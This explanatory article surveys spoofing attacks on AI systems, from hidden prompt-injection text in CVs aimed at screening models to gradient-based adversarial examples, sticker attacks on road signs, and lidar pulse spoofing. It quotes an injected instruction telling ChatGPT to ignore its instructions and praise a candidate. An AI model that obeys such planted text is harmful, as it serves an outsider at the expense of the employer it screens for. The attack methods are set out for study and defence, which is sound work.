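# Spoofing and deception attacks on AI systems, and why well-designed systems remain vulnerable

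## What does it mean to spoof an AI system?

Spoofing an AI system means getting it to treat a false input, signal or identity as genuine. The target can be a car's camera, a bank's voice check, a spam filter or a language model, which reads and writes text, like the one behind ChatGPT. The attacker usually doesn't need to break into the system, because it already takes in road signs, voices or documents from outside, and the attacker can craft one that it will get wrong.

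Job applications are one example, because many employers now have a language model read CVs before any person does. Louis Taylor, a recruiter in Britain, was checking applications for an engineering post when he noticed a line at the foot of one CV telling ChatGPT to ignore its instructions and praise the candidate. The applicant had typed the line in white on a white page, and Taylor saw it only because he had switched all the text to black, according to The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025).

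To find out how common this is, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched 196,682 CVs that the recruiting company hireEZ had collected between 2019 and 2025. Their detector flagged 2,030 of them, about 1%, as containing hidden text meant to influence a machine. They call that a lower bound, which is slightly too strong, because their manual check found that roughly one in seven flags was a false alarm. They also checked 100 of the unflagged CVs and found no missed cases, but a sample that small cannot rule out hidden text in 2 or 3% of unflagged CVs, which would be more than the detector caught. The data support little more than an estimate of around 1%, possibly higher.

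Over 90% of the CVs flagged for hidden text contained no command, only concealed skills, job titles and other keywords. Some dated from 2019, before language models screened many CVs, so those applicants must have been aiming at ordinary keyword search. The share of CVs with hidden text fell from around 1.5% to 1.0% between July 2024 and November 2025. Kingery (2026), in *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, a Duke University news release, mentions a sevenfold rise in the number of such CVs over the same months, when applications of every kind were growing.

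No one knows whether the trick has got anyone a job. Zhang and colleagues chose not to test that, for ethical reasons, and at hireEZ a person makes the final decision. But *AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (2025) describes laboratory tests on nine models in which some attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time. Results varied widely with the model, the method and the position of the text in the CV. For one model, the average success rate ranged from 41% to 54% depending on position, and a defence written into the model's instructions reduced it by between 2.5 and 11 percentage points.

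### Error, bugs and misuse

The term "spoofing" was used in computer security before modern AI. The *spoofing* entry in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary gives a narrow sense, faking the sender's address on a message, and a broad one, "the deliberate inducement of a user or resource to take incorrect action". The broad sense is the useful one here, and "deliberate" is the most important word in it.

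A screening model makes an ordinary error when it marks down a good engineer because her CV has an unusual layout. Nobody chose the layout to produce that result, and the next applicant's layout will probably be fine. In spoofing, someone chooses an input because it makes the system fail, and can reuse it. It can be hard to tell who intended the failure, though. The CV researchers accuse no one of malice, since some applicants may have downloaded a template without knowing it contained hidden text. In that case, the spoofer would be whoever made the template.

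A spoof also differs from a bug. If the screening program crashes on CVs longer than twenty pages, the code doesn't do what its programmers intended, and a patch fixes it. Taylor's CV could lead to a wrong result even with every part working as designed. The extraction software correctly extracted all the text from the file, and a language model would then have read what it received.

Misuse differs from spoofing in who the attacker is. In a jailbreak, a system's own user tries to make a model produce what its developer forbids, such as instructions for a crime. The applicant with the white text is instead an outsider deceiving the screening system's user, the employer. In indirect prompt injection, an outsider plants text in content that a language model was going to process anyway, and the text makes the model follow the outsider's instructions. Zhang and colleagues also use "prompt injection"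 for hidden keywords. Most of their CVs contain no instruction, so they do not meet the stricter definition, but they are still spoofing because the machine reads text that the recruiter never sees. The difference matters for detection. Two general-purpose detectors designed to look for commands caught 5% and 7% of the confirmed cases in a test set of 10,000 CVs.

### Average cases and the worst case

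The way machine-learning models are built helps explain why competent people produce systems with this weakness. A model is a function with a very large number of adjustable settings. Developers feed it examples with known answers, and a training procedure adjusts the settings until the model's answers come close to the known ones. Developers don't write a rule for what a stop sign looks like. After training, they test the model on new examples of the same kind and measure how often it is right.

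That test measures an average. Write *f* for the model, *x* for an input, *y* for the correct answer and *L* for the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The developers want a small value of

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(f(x),y)\big]$$

where the $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the inputs that ordinarily turn up. An attacker does not draw inputs from the ordinary run. The attacker starts from some input and looks for the most damaging alteration within reach, so the quantity that matters is closer to

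$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x':\,D(x,x')<\epsilon} L(f(x'),y)\Big]$$

Robustness is how well a system keeps behaving correctly when someone chooses its inputs to make it fail. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives one common way to define it, which is to find the worst error an attacker can cause by altering each input within a set limit, then average those errors across inputs. Testers can estimate the average from a few hundred or a few thousand samples. Finding the worst error for each input requires a search over every permitted alteration, which is usually impossible to do exactly, so testers attack the system themselves and see how far they get. If their attack is weak, the system looks more robust than it is.

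A system that rarely fails on random inputs can still be very vulnerable to a deliberate attack. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails on one input in a billion. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure, so the developer will almost certainly report, truthfully, that none occurred. An attacker who can work out which input causes the failure can still trigger it on the first try.

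Even the second formula averages over the starting inputs. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) criticizes the standard scores for the same reason. A result such as "90% robust accuracy" when no pixel may change by more than 4 steps out of 255 describes the typical image, but not how small a change can flip the classification of the easiest ones. Real attackers can often choose the starting input as well as the change they make to it.

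A system built with integrity, in the everyday sense that its makers were honest and competent and planted no hidden flaw, may still fail on the worst input, because its makers could only prepare for the cases they could foresee. (In security engineering, "integrity" means freedom from tampering.) Competent makers do test for such failures, and Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, urge designers to simulate attacks before release rather than wait for them. But Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works, and a list of failed attacks, however long, does not show that. Good average scores can also mislead. Biggio and Roli describe two hypothetical classifiers, one of which is more accurate on clean inputs but fails sooner as the attack gets stronger, so anyone choosing on accuracy alone would pick the one that is easier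 to attack.

The field learned this from spam. Biggio and Roli report that in 2004 and 2005, researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes to the wording would get junk mail past simple learned filters while leaving it readable. Spammers were misspelling suspicious words and padding messages with innocent ones, and in 2005 they began putting the message inside a picture, where text filters could not read it.

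### The attacker's goal, knowledge, access and timing

Whether an AI system can be fooled depends on who is trying to fool it. The usual reference for describing attackers is NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2; Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), revised in March 2025. It covers only attacks, not design flaws that cause failures such as inaccuracy when nobody is attacking.

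The three traditional categories of attacker goals are making the system unavailable to others, making it produce the wrong output, and extracting private information. For generative AI, which produces text or images, Vassilev and colleagues add a fourth, getting around the owner's restrictions on use. The job applicant wants a wrong output, namely a better ranking.

An attacker's knowledge of a model ranges from white-box, which covers its internals and training data, to black-box, where the attacker can at most send it inputs and see its answers, with grey-box in between. Few real attackers have white-box knowledge, but testers assume it because a system that withstands a fully informed attacker will also withstand one who knows less, while the reverse isn't necessarily true. Since the nineteenth century, cryptographers have similarly assumed that the enemy knows the design and have kept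 only a replaceable key secret.

Keeping the model secret also gives only limited protection. Biggio and Roli point out that even a "zero-knowledge" attacker knows what the system is for and roughly what data it must have learned from. In research from before 2025, black-box attackers typically needed fewer than 1,000 queries to fool a classifier, and some avoided most of those queries by training a stand-in model and attacking that. The applicants in Zhang and colleagues' threat model have even less access, since they can neither see the screening system nor query it. Crude methods are often enough. In an older case that Vassilev and colleagues describe, researchers examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 that were deliberate evasions. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, without using the mathematical optimisation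 common in research papers.

Access means what the attacker can reach, which may be the training data, the model itself, its source code, the input at the moment of use, or a document or web page that the system will later read. The applicant controls one file, which is enough. Access also largely determines when the attack happens. Someone who can reach the training data attacks during training, while nearly everyone else has to wait until the model is in use.

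NIST sorts attacks on generative AI into evasion, poisoning, privacy and misuse. Evasion, in which an attacker gives a finished system an input that it misjudges, is the clearest form of deception. Poisoning, which corrupts what a system learns from, retrieves or remembers, is deception that takes effect later. Most privacy attacks fall outside the subject because they don't involve deception. For example, an attacker can work out from a model's answers whether a certain patient's record was in its training data without passing off anything false as genuine. An email that tricks an assistant into forwarding its owner's private mail is still within the subject, because the deception causes the leak. Security engineers call the tricked program a "confused deputy".

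Misuse is harder to classify. Some jailbreaks disguise a forbidden request as fiction or put it in an unusual encoding so that the model fails to treat it as forbidden. This is a kind of deception, but the deceiver is the user, who gets what they asked for. The table therefore includes jailbreaks as a borderline case.

| Family | What the attacker fakes | Who can do it | What the system then does wrong |
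|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | The content of an image, file or text, altered on purpose | Anyone who can submit an input or place an object in view | Gives the wrong label or score, such as "harmless" for a malicious program |
| Sensor spoofing | A physical signal, such as laser pulses or satellite-navigation signals | Someone with a transmitter in range | Detects an obstacle that is not there, or miscalculates its own position |
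| Presentation attack | A face, voice or fingerprint, by means of a mask, photograph or recording | Someone with a copy of the victim's trait | Accepts an impostor, or fails to recognise a person |
| Indirect prompt injection | An instruction, planted in an email, web page or CV | Anyone whose content the system reads | Carries out the outsider's wishes in place of its user's |
| Poisoning | Training examples, reference documents or stored memories | Anyone who can add to those sources | Learns or repeats something false |
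| Backdoor | A model or dataset that looks sound | A supplier, or a contributor of training data | Works normally until a chosen trigger appears, then misbehaves |
| Jailbreak (borderline) | The nature or purpose of a request | The system's own user | Produces what its developer forbids |

### What an attack success rate counts

Most of the evidence about these attacks is reported as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal under stated conditions. The conditions matter as much as the number. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines how jailbreak studies calculate this rate. A typical study takes a list of forbidden requests, attacks a model with each, and has a judge, either a person or another model, decide whether the response counts as a success. The resulting rate is the share of goals met rather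 than the share of attempts that worked, and there is no limit on the number of attempts per goal. One older comparison reported rates of 89% for a new method and 31% for its rival, but it had 392 responses per request to pick from with the new method and only one with the rival.

The goals may be badly chosen. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 "harmful" requests, some of which asked for things like advice on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering would clearly break the developer's policy for one of the ten requests in the political category. Models "failed" on between 31% and 52% of the whole set before anyone attacked them. These rates reflect the choice of requests more than weaknesses in the models.

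Then there is the judge. If α is the true success rate, the rate that a study can expect to report is

$$\text{reported rate} = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues work through two systems that attackers truly beat half the time, scored by a judge that is right about 80% of the responses from each. On the first system the judge recognises 76% of the successes and miscounts 16% of the failures, and the reported rate is 46%. On the second the figures are 90% and 30%, and the reported rate is 60%. The two systems are equally easy to beat, and a reader comparing the published numbers would conclude that one is a good deal safer.

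## How can a change nobody notices alter a model's answer?

An image classifier weighs evidence from every pixel in a picture. An attacker can change each pixel by an amount too small to see, choosing each change so that they all shift the evidence in the same direction. These small shifts can add up to enough to change the classifier's answer. The altered picture is called an adversarial example.

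Two groups reported such attacks in 2013. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), first presented in 2013, describes attacks on programs that detect malicious PDF files. These programs score each file and flag it if the score is too high. The researchers calculated which changes to a file would lower its score fastest, made a small change in that direction, and repeated the process. Removing content from a PDF isn't feasible, so they could only add to it. According to the survey *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), adding fewer than ten keywords was enough to get past a simple linear detector in early attacks of this kind.

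Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same weakness in deep networks that recognise photographs. They searched for the smallest change that would make a network give a chosen wrong label, and found one for every image they tried. AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, labelled a series of altered photographs "ostrich". The average change was about 0.65% of the range from black to white, or less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

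Random changes did far less harm than deliberate ones. A classifier still got 51% of handwritten digits right after random noise had made them hardly readable to people. Deliberate changes about a sixteenth as strong reduced accuracy to zero.

### Following the gradient

Finding a good alteration was slow at first. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) reduced the search to a single step, using a calculation that every developer already runs during training. Software calculates how much the loss would rise or fall if each of the model's settings changed slightly. The same software can calculate the gradient for an image, which is a list of numbers showing how much the loss would change if each pixel value changed slightly.

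Write $J(x)$ for the loss on input $x$ (the $L$ of the earlier formulas), $g_i$ for the gradient at pixel value $i$, and $\eta_i$ for the attacker's change to it. For small changes,

$$J(x+\eta)\approx J(x)+\sum_i \eta_i\, g_i$$

Suppose the attacker may move each value by at most $\varepsilon$. The terms in the sum don't affect one another, so the attacker can maximise each separately, by moving up by $\varepsilon$ where $g_i$ is positive and down by $\varepsilon$ where it is negative. That gives the fast gradient sign method:

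$$x' = x+\varepsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x)\big)$$

The loss rises by roughly $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the sizes of all the $g_i$. With $\varepsilon=0.007$ on a scale from 0 to 1, Goodfellow and colleagues changed the label that GoogLeNet, another photograph classifier, gave to an image. On handwritten digits they used $\varepsilon=0.25$, and one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. People can still read these digits, but a change of a quarter of the brightness range is easy to see, so the result is evidence that networks make confident errors, not that invisible changes cause them.

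A single step relies on the gradient at the starting point, which becomes less accurate as the image moves away from it. The usual remedy is to take many small steps and recalculate the gradient each time. This is projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard test:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x^{t})\big)\Big)$$

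Here $\alpha$ is the size of one step, and $\Pi$ pulls back any pixel value that has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from the original. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer lowers the loss for that answer instead of raising the loss for the right one.

Testers use this attack to estimate the worst case. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at different altered images, but with very similar losses. That suggests other gradient-based attacks won't do much better, although the researchers point out that the search could have missed a much worse alteration.

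### Why tiny changes add up

The arithmetic is easiest to see in a linear model that labels photographs "cat" or "dog". A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1. The model multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. It outputs "cat" if the total is positive and "dog" if it is negative. In this example, the weights have an average size of 0.01, ignoring their signs.

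The attacker moves every number by 1/255, the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record, up or down depending on the sign of its weight. Every change then pushes the total the same way:

$$150{,}528\times 0.01\times\tfrac{1}{255}\approx 5.9$$

If the total is a log-odds, as in many classifiers, a shift of 5.9 can turn 95% confidence in "cat" into 95% confidence in "dog".

Now let a coin toss decide the direction of each change. Most of the changes cancel out. If $n$ independent changes each move the total by an amount $c$, up or down with equal chance, each has variance $c^2$ and the variances add up to $nc^2$. The typical size of the total change is the square root of that, $c\sqrt{n}$. If all the weights are equal in size, this comes to

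$$\sqrt{150{,}528}\times 0.01\times\tfrac{1}{255}\approx 0.015$$

The attacker's shift is $nc$ and the random one is $c\sqrt{n}$, so the attacker's is larger by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, which is 388 here. For a 28-by-28-pixel image of a handwritten digit, the factor is only 28. The factor doesn't depend on the size of the steps or the overall scale of the weights. Unequal weights reduce it somewhat. If the weights follow a bell curve, the random shift is about 0.019 and the factor is around 310.

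This is why a model that classifies grainy photographs accurately may have no protection against an attacker. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on images of digits with random noise added, up to the attacker's limit of $\varepsilon$, and the networks still misclassified between 86% and 90% of adversarial examples.

The linear sum explains how many small changes can have a large effect, but it does not accurately describe how a deep network responds. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for the same explanation to hold, and the success of their one-step attack supports that. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports a direct test that went against their argument. A deep network of the common type consists of many linear pieces joined together. If the explanation were fully right, an image and its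 adversarial version should lie on the same piece. They lay on different ones, and the network's response bent more along the attack direction than along a random direction.

### Attacking a model from outside

An attacker who can't see inside a model can't calculate its gradient but may be able to estimate it. If the model returns a score, the attacker can submit an image, change it slightly, resubmit it and see how the score changes. Testing one number at a time would take more than 150,000 queries for the photograph above, but practical methods change many numbers at once and need far fewer queries.

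The attacker can also build an adversarial example against a different model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target. Szegedy and colleagues made adversarial digits for each of six small models and tried them on the other five. Error rates ranged from 2% to 87%, with the highest between two linear classifiers that differed only in one training setting. Between two neural networks of different sizes, the error rate was 7% in one direction and 20% in the other, while stronger random noise caused no errors in either network. Some adversarial examples also fooled networks trained on a separate set of images.

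Attackers can improve their chances by making the stand-in model more like the target. In the limited-knowledge attack that Biggio and colleagues describe, the attacker collects files of the kind the target classifies, has the target label them, and trains the stand-in on those labels.

### Useful patterns that people cannot see

Surprisingly, an image tuned to fool one network can also fool another. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that this happens because both networks have learned the same real patterns. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With labels $y$ of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, so that the average of $y\cdot f(x)$ is positive. It is robust if the average stays positive even after an attacker has made the worst permitted change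 to each image. A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary images, but an attacker can make it disagree with the label by changing the image slightly. The shape of an animal's ears is probably a robust feature, while a faint texture that is more common in photographs of cats might be a non-robust one.

To find out whether such features exist, they built a training set whose labels looked wrong to any person. They started with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each photograph, they picked a class at random and used a gradient attack to alter the picture slightly until an ordinary network put it in that class. They then labeled the picture with that class. A picture of a dog might now have the label "cat", though the only cat-like thing about it was an alteration that people could hardly see.

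A new network trained on this set and tested on unaltered photographs with the correct labels got 63.3% right. A network trained on the original set got 95.3%, and guessing would get 10%.

A second version of the experiment addressed the possibility that the alterations had carried over a little of the visible appearance of cats. Instead of choosing the new class at random, the researchers always moved each class to the same other class, so that every dog, for instance, became a "cat". Anything visible in the pictures was now consistently associated with the wrong class, but the new network still got 43.7% right. On larger photographs from the ImageNet collection, the score was 87.9% with random classes and 64.4% with fixed ones.

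The new networks could only have learned this from the alterations, so the alterations must contain patterns that help to identify objects in ordinary photographs. A model trained for accuracy will learn any pattern that improves its accuracy, whether or not a person can see it. A developer can therefore do everything properly and still produce a model that an attacker can fool, because some of the patterns it relies on are useful evidence in ordinary photographs but easy to fake.

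This also helps explain transfer. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the second relabelled set. The better a design learned from that set, the more often adversarial examples made for the original network fooled ordinary networks of that design.

Later work supports the main finding. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) describes a similar relabelling experiment on five collections of medical and biological images. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (Li and Li, 2024) proves that, in a simplified setting, ordinary training mainly learns the non-robust features. The patterns may also be partly recognisable to people. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) averaged the alterations from many networks and found recognisable shapes, including a frog.

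Non-robust features do not account for every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged this, citing a researcher who had built examples that fooled one network but contained nothing another network could learn from. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and identifies them by testing each altered image on four more copies of the network, each trained from a different random start. If the copies also change their answers, the alteration has used a pattern the networks share, but if only the original does, it has exploited a quirk of that network.

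Attacks that exploit these quirks are easily disrupted. When Crawford and colleagues applied random crops, flips, rotations and colour changes to examples designed not to transfer to other networks, the network returned to the correct label for 86% of them. Examples from a standard attack kept their wrong label 95% of the time. Attacks using quirks made up a sizable share of successful attacks when the permitted change was very small, but most larger attacks used patterns that networks share.

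Crawford and colleagues also weaken a second claim from 2019. Ilyas and colleagues had reported that ordinary training on a dataset they built to contain only robust features produced a fairly robust network. In the replication, such a network classified just 2.0% of images correctly when each pixel could change by up to 8 steps out of 255, compared with 61.6% for a network trained directly on adversarial examples. Crawford and colleagues found that the supposedly robust images still contained non-robust features. Cleaning the data is a much less practical remedy than the original result suggested.

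Researchers also dispute how real these features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) compares ways of training and, as *Natural Jammers* (2026) summarises it, argues that non-robust features are shortcuts that help only when a network learns from labelled examples. That would limit what we can learn from them about images in general, but many classifiers do learn from labels. *Natural Jammers* adds that these features can mislead a network even on unaltered photographs.

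### Rival explanations

The newer explanations have less direct evidence than the relabelling experiment provided, but they address what happens inside the network, which the experiment left open.

One reason is superposition. A network represents each concept as a direction in the space of its internal values, and it usually has more concepts than that space has dimensions. The directions cannot all be at right angles, so activating one concept slightly activates others. Ordinary inputs activate few concepts at once, so the interference stays small. An attacker can slightly activate many concepts at once so that their interference adds up on the target concept inside the network, just as many small input changes add up in a linear model.

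Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this in toy networks that had to represent 100 features with only 20 internal units. They controlled the amount of superposition by changing how often each feature appeared. More superposition generally made the networks easier to attack, and training the networks on adversarial examples reduced superposition. In ResNet18, a real image classifier, they could not control superposition or measure it directly, so they could only show that an indirect indicator of it was lower in more robust versions.

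In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) used the arrangement of concepts in a small artificial network to predict the most damaging change to an input. They then searched for attacks with projected gradient descent, a standard method. The predicted and discovered changes had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. The rate at which attacks transferred between separately trained networks rose from 5% to 98% as the researchers made the networks arrange their concepts more alike.

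Their results on image classifiers are less clear. In a ten-class network with an artificial bottleneck of two dimensions, the overlap between classes predicted the pattern of an attack with a correlation of 0.89, but with ten dimensions the correlation fell to 0.16. The two-dimensional network classified only 59% of ordinary images correctly, so it isn't a typical classifier. The correlation also rose without any bottleneck when the researchers heavily applied a common training technique that discourages large weights. They conclude that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but isn't necessary for it, which seems right.

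In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) tried to join the two accounts. Training a toy network with 30 robust and 70 non-robust features on adversarial examples made it discard all the non-robust features and keep all the robust ones, which left fewer features to pack together. But Elimadi had made the non-robust features 30 times weaker than the robust ones, so their loss isn't very surprising.

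Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, look at how much of the space of possible images a network assigns to each class. For images made up of 150,528 numbers, as in the worked example, the region that a standard network confidently labels as one class extends in more than 130,000 dimensions, while real photographs of that class vary in only about 20. Most of the images in this region look like noise to people. The region is so large that almost any picture lies close to it, so a small change is enough to move a picture into the wrong class.

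The researchers predicted that more robust networks would have lower-dimensional regions, and found this pattern across 18 networks. Even the most robust network had regions of about 250 dimensions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of the same small size. This is a correlation, and the method may exaggerate part of it. The researchers sampled each region by starting from random noise and altering it until the network was confident. If the region is close to the starting noise, the samples remain almost random and therefore look high-dimensional, so the measured dimension partly reflects how far away the region is.

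### Image attacks on current models

Chatbots that accept pictures have the same weakness. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images in text, uses an encoder to turn the picture into a list of numbers. Companies such as OpenAI don't publish the encoders in their commercial models, but anyone can download others, including OpenAI's older CLIP. A common attack alters a picture until several public encoders give it nearly the same numbers as a different picture. The attacker then submits the altered picture to the commercial model, counting on the effect to transfer to its private encoder.

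*Beyond Random Starts* (2026) cites an earlier attack with a reported success rate of over 90% against OpenAI's GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. But success rates depend on how the attack is set up. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) notes that plain transfer works less well on commercial models, because they differ more from the public ones. Its tests on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5.4 therefore use a stronger version, which attacks several public models together and varies the image during the search.

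More recent models also fail. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), researchers submitted altered pictures to a GPT-5 model, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 through ordinary browser interfaces. All three models described a panda as a dog, and a pizza in terms of elephants and their surroundings. These are selected examples, so they show that the attack can work on such models but not how often it does.

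In all these cases the attacker supplies a digital file and controls every pixel value in it. A printed pattern also has to work despite the effects of the camera, the lighting and the distance.

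## Can vehicles and drones be fooled on the road and in the air?

A moving car's camera photographs a road sign from a new distance and angle in every frame, so an alteration that fools the car's software in one frame may fail in the next. The camera may not pick up faint changes, a printer may not reproduce the exact colours, and the attacker can alter the sign but not the background. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, overcame these problems with black and white stickers on a stop sign.

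They photographed signs at various distances and angles and in different light, then made more versions by cropping, brightening and distorting the pictures. Next they used gradients to search for a single pattern that would work across the whole collection:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\lambda\,\lVert M\delta\rVert+\mathrm{NPS}+\mathbb{E}_{i}\Big[J\big(x_i+T_i(M\delta),\,y^*\big)\Big]$$

Here $\delta$ is the pattern, $x_i$ is one of the pictures, and $J$ is the loss for the wrong answer $y^*$ that the attacker wants. The mask $M$ removes any part of the pattern outside the stickers, and $T_i$ turns and resizes the pattern to match the sign in picture $i$. The first term keeps the change small, and $\lambda$ sets how much that matters. NPS, the "non-printability score", rises when the pattern needs colours that a printer can't produce. To place the stickers, the researchers first let the search alter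 the whole sign and looked at where the changes concentrated. They shaped the stickers to look like graffiti, which most people ignore.

A classifier labelled a real stop sign with these stickers as a 45 mph speed limit sign at all 15 combinations of distance and angle in the laboratory test, from 5 to 40 feet. The researchers also filmed the sign with a phone from a car travelling at up to 20 mph, and the classifier made the same error in 84.8% of the sampled frames. A second classifier failed in 80% of the stationary tests and 87.5% of the drive-by frames. Stickers in the shape of graffiti words had a lower success rate, 67%.

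The attackers in this experiment had several advantages. They had built both classifiers and had full access to them. They also cropped each picture by hand so that the sign filled it. When they used partly random crops instead, the average success rate fell to 70% on one classifier and 60% on the other. A car, however, first needs a detector to find the sign in a whole street scene. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) raised this objection, and Eykholt and colleagues responded with an improved attack that fooled a detector. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) then reported the first success against a commercial system in a real car.

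### Tests on production cars

Those early results left open whether such attacks work on cars in general. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, borrowed or rented four popular car models from 2023 and 2024 and drove them past altered signs on the roof of a parking structure. They rebuilt three published attacks that hide a sign from the car, including the method of Eykholt and colleagues. The carmakers' software was secret, so they designed a version of each attack against each of two public sign-recognition models and hoped it would also work on the cars. With five pairings of car and sign, this made 30 combinations, which they ran three times each.

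In 28 of the 30 combinations, the car recognised the sign every time. The other two hid a stop sign from the same car on all three runs, and one of them used the method of Eykholt and colleagues. That car still recognised an altered speed-limit sign. A third attack, whose inventors had reported success against an unnamed commercial car, failed on all four cars. The overall success rate was 6.7%, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% when transferring their attacks between models.

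Wang and colleagues estimate that their sample represents at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. They counted every car sold by the brands involved but tested only one model from each, so the estimate is too high.

While looking for an explanation, they found that three of the four cars remember signs. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it, waited up to a minute and then drove on. These three cars still acted as if the sign were there until they had passed the spot. An attacker therefore needs to fool such a car only once to make it register a fake sign, but has to fool it at every moment when it might detect a real sign to keep that sign hidden.

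Suppose the car has $m$ separate chances to detect a sign as it approaches, and the attack works on each with probability $x$. Then

$$P(\text{hide a real sign})=x^m,\qquad P(\text{plant a fake sign})=1-(1-x)^m$$

With $x=0.5$ and five chances, hiding succeeds 3% of the time and planting succeeds 97% of the time. Wang and colleagues applied a more detailed version of this formula to attacks on research models. Even with full access to the model, the method of Eykholt and colleagues succeeded in 57% of frames but only 6.6% of approaches. Wang and colleagues calculated that another method, which can both hide and plant signs, would hide a real stop sign 12% of the time and plant a fake one 64% of the time without access to the model.

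The formula wrongly treats the chances as independent. A sticker that fools a model at 20 metres will probably also fool it at 19, so hiding is likely to be somewhat easier than the formula predicts, and planting somewhat harder. Memory also can't explain the differences between the four cars. The car that missed the stop signs has a memory, and the one car without a memory resisted all six attacks against it. Differences in the cars' recognition models probably mattered more.

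The researchers also ran the tests at 5 mph for safety. A slow car has many more chances to detect a sign than one at 30 mph, so hiding a sign might work more often on an ordinary road. They did not try fake signs on the four cars, although their analysis suggests that fake signs are the greater danger.

### False laser echoes

Many self-driving vehicles also carry lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. It fires a pulse, waits for the reflection, and calculates the distance $d$ from the delay $t$ and the speed of light $c$:

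$$d=\frac{c\,t}{2}$$

A reflection from an object 30 metres away returns after about 200 nanoseconds. The sensor fires many pulses in different directions to build a "point cloud", a three-dimensional map of dots that software searches for cars and people. The sensor accepts light of the right wavelength that arrives at a plausible time. If an attacker's pulse arrives 100 nanoseconds after the sensor fires, the sensor records a point at 15 metres, whether or not anything is there.

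The timing is difficult. An attacker 50 metres away who sends each pulse back can't create a false point closer than 50 metres, because the light has to travel both ways. To fake an object at 10 metres, the attacker has to fire about 100 nanoseconds before the lidar does. This works only if the lidar fires in a predictable pattern, which the attacker can learn by watching its pulses. With enough well-timed pulses, the attacker can make the lidar detect a wall or car that isn't there.

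Attackers can also use false echoes to hide a real object. Lidars ignore echoes from very close range. *You Can't See Me* (2022) describes an attack that places a strong false echo inside this range. The sensor keeps the strongest echo and drops the real one, then discards the false echo as too close, so no point remains. A cruder method floods the sensor with rapid pulses without trying to match its timing. Almost every measurement then picks up a false pulse, and the points that made up a pedestrian scatter to random distances.

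Nearly all the early research used one older lidar sensor, the Velodyne VLP-16. In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) tested nine sensors, including newer ones that vary the timing of their pulses or give them a "fingerprint" so the sensor can recognise its own. With better equipment, they injected more than 6,000 false points into the VLP-16, compared with about 200 in earlier work, but it was the only sensor on which they could draw a chosen shape. Random timing prevents attackers from injecting or removing points precisely, because they can't predict the next pulse. It doesn't stop them from flooding the sensor, which needs no prediction, but fingerprinting gives more protection against this.

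The makers added both features to stop lidars from interfering with one another, and security was a side effect. A typical fingerprint is just the gap between two pulses, which a fast enough flood of pulses can match by chance. A more complex fingerprint would need more pulses, which could raise the total laser power enough to harm people's eyes or leave less power for measuring distant objects.

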